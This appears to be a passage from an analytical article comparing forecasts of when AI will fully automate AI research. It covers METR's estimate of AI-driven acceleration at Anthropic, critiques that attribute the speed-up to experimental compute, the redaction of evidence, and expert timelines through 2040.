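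The group made a new forecast with the same model and input ranges, but used only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those histories was February 2027. In the median case, AI matched a typical researcher's taste in September 2026, and further automation then accelerated progress.

This procedure has the same weakness as reweighting the running club's rules after a result that all of them missed. Selecting the fastest 4% of histories favours inputs that produce very rapid feedback, whether or not that feedback caused the result. The group looked for errors in the model, including wrong inputs and missing mechanisms, but reached no firm conclusion.

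Another observation makes the selected histories less extreme. The group also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast date moved later. That may seem odd, since an extra sign of AI assistance in May sounds like evidence for faster progress. But what matters for the forecast is how quickly the speed-up grew:

| Speed-up in May | Speed-up in November | Speed-up minus 1 doubled every |
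|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months |

When the May value isn't fixed, histories that reach 1.7 in November usually rise more steeply than the second row. Fixing the May value at 1.2 removes the steepest histories, and the rest take longer to reach a SAR.

### How much comes from the faster pace

The group's dates make it possible to roughly separate the effect of the present pace from that of assumed further acceleration. If the recent pace held, a SAR would arrive 8 to 10 months after November. If progress fell back to the old pace, which METR puts at 1.9 times slower, the same progress would take 15 to 19 months.

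| Assumption | SAR arrives | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's August forecast | end of 2028 | – |
| New starting point, old pace | February to June 2028 | 7–10 months earlier |
| New starting point, recent pace | July to September 2027 | 7–9 months earlier |
| Recent pace plus feedback | February 2027 | 5–7 months earlier |

Further acceleration accounts for at most a third of the 22 months between the first date and the last. Its real share is probably smaller, because the histories behind the February date also start with better research taste. The first step is the least certain, because the August forecast came from other methods and already included some acceleration.

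Someone who rejects every kind of feedback from now on would therefore still have to move the forecast more than a year earlier. But assuming a constant pace is less cautious than it looks, because if Cotra is right that ideas are becoming harder to find at an increasing rate, the recent pace will continue only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Using METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers instead of 1.9 would lengthen the wait at a constant pace by about three or four months.

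### Computing power as a rival explanation

The most detailed criticism concerns the cause of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes in the calculation that experimental computing power stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks this very unlikely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power relative to the trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

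The model is a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. To triple software progress with labour alone, labour must grow 3^(1/0.55) = 7.4-fold. If computing power for experiments grows as much as labour, tripling both is enough, so a far smaller uplift would explain METR's result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50%.

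AI may still have caused the increase indirectly, by giving Anthropic more reason to buy or divert the computing power. But a forecast needs to distinguish this from a direct effect, because a company can't raise the share of its computing power that goes to experiments beyond 100%. The boost from raising that share would fade, much as growth in reinforcement learning must slow once it outgrows its small base.

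Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that staff report. In the same model, a sevenfold uplift multiplies research effort by 7^0.55 = 2.9. Losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would divide research effort by about as much, so if staff were right, Anthropic should be willing to accept that loss rather than give up its best models. If quadrupling the staff is worth only as much as doubling everyone's speed, a sevenfold speedup is worth as much as having 7² = 49 times the staff, and Anthropic should also be willing to lose 98% of its researchers to keep the models. Tadepalli suspects that most Anthropic researchers would reject both trades.

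OpenAI did ask its researchers about such trades, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies an uplift of about 1.3. This is good evidence that people give lower figures when they have to say what they would give up. However, the 1.3 figure understates the total uplift because GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers. OpenAI's experience may also differ from Anthropic's.

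Tadepalli is also doubtful because Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. That would be hard to explain if having the best internal models gave a company a decisive lead in research. However, the gap between unreleased models may still be large.

### Redactions and benchmarks

Outsiders cannot determine what caused the doubled pace, because the relevant evidence is secret. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public report omits the reasons for ruling out training computation as the cause, as well as the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic withheld information that competitors could use to speed up their own work.

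Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher value plausible. METR used Anthropic's figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

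The secrecy also makes the agreement among forecasts weaker evidence that they are right. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both started from METR's estimate. Greenblatt helped with Cotra's modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her article. If METR misjudged the redacted evidence, all their dates would be wrong in the same direction.

AECI mostly covers tasks with clear goals and checkable results, and Lorica considers it unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so fewer hard questions remain for measuring the newest models.

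Patel counters that AI has produced hundreds of important results in mathematics by solving well-defined problems, even though this matters less there than finding new concepts. Patel argues that the same strengths should be even more useful to AI companies, because they mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and they can test that. The argument is persuasive for improvements that a company can test quickly and cheaply, but weaker for decisions about the largest training runs, where each test is expensive. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training on its own.

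### From 2027 to 2040

Patel had previously expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now forecasts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because such systems lack basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel 2026). The forecast depends on automated research finding how to provide those abilities.

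Tadepalli thinks this step deserves more doubt. A SAR might automate AI research but still lack the data to master other fields. METR's assessment concerns progress towards automated research, so it gives no reason to revise views on what comes afterwards.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against expecting superintelligence that year. Small differences in acceleration can change the date a lot, as the calculation with m showed.

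The researcher Ege Erdil expects the slowest progress of this group. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Such an AI could exist before full automation, which also requires machines to do all physical work. Under the planning rule from the running club's lease, someone for whom being late is four times as bad as being early should prepare for the date with a 20% chance. On Erdil's figures, that person would prepare for such an AI by the end of 2028.
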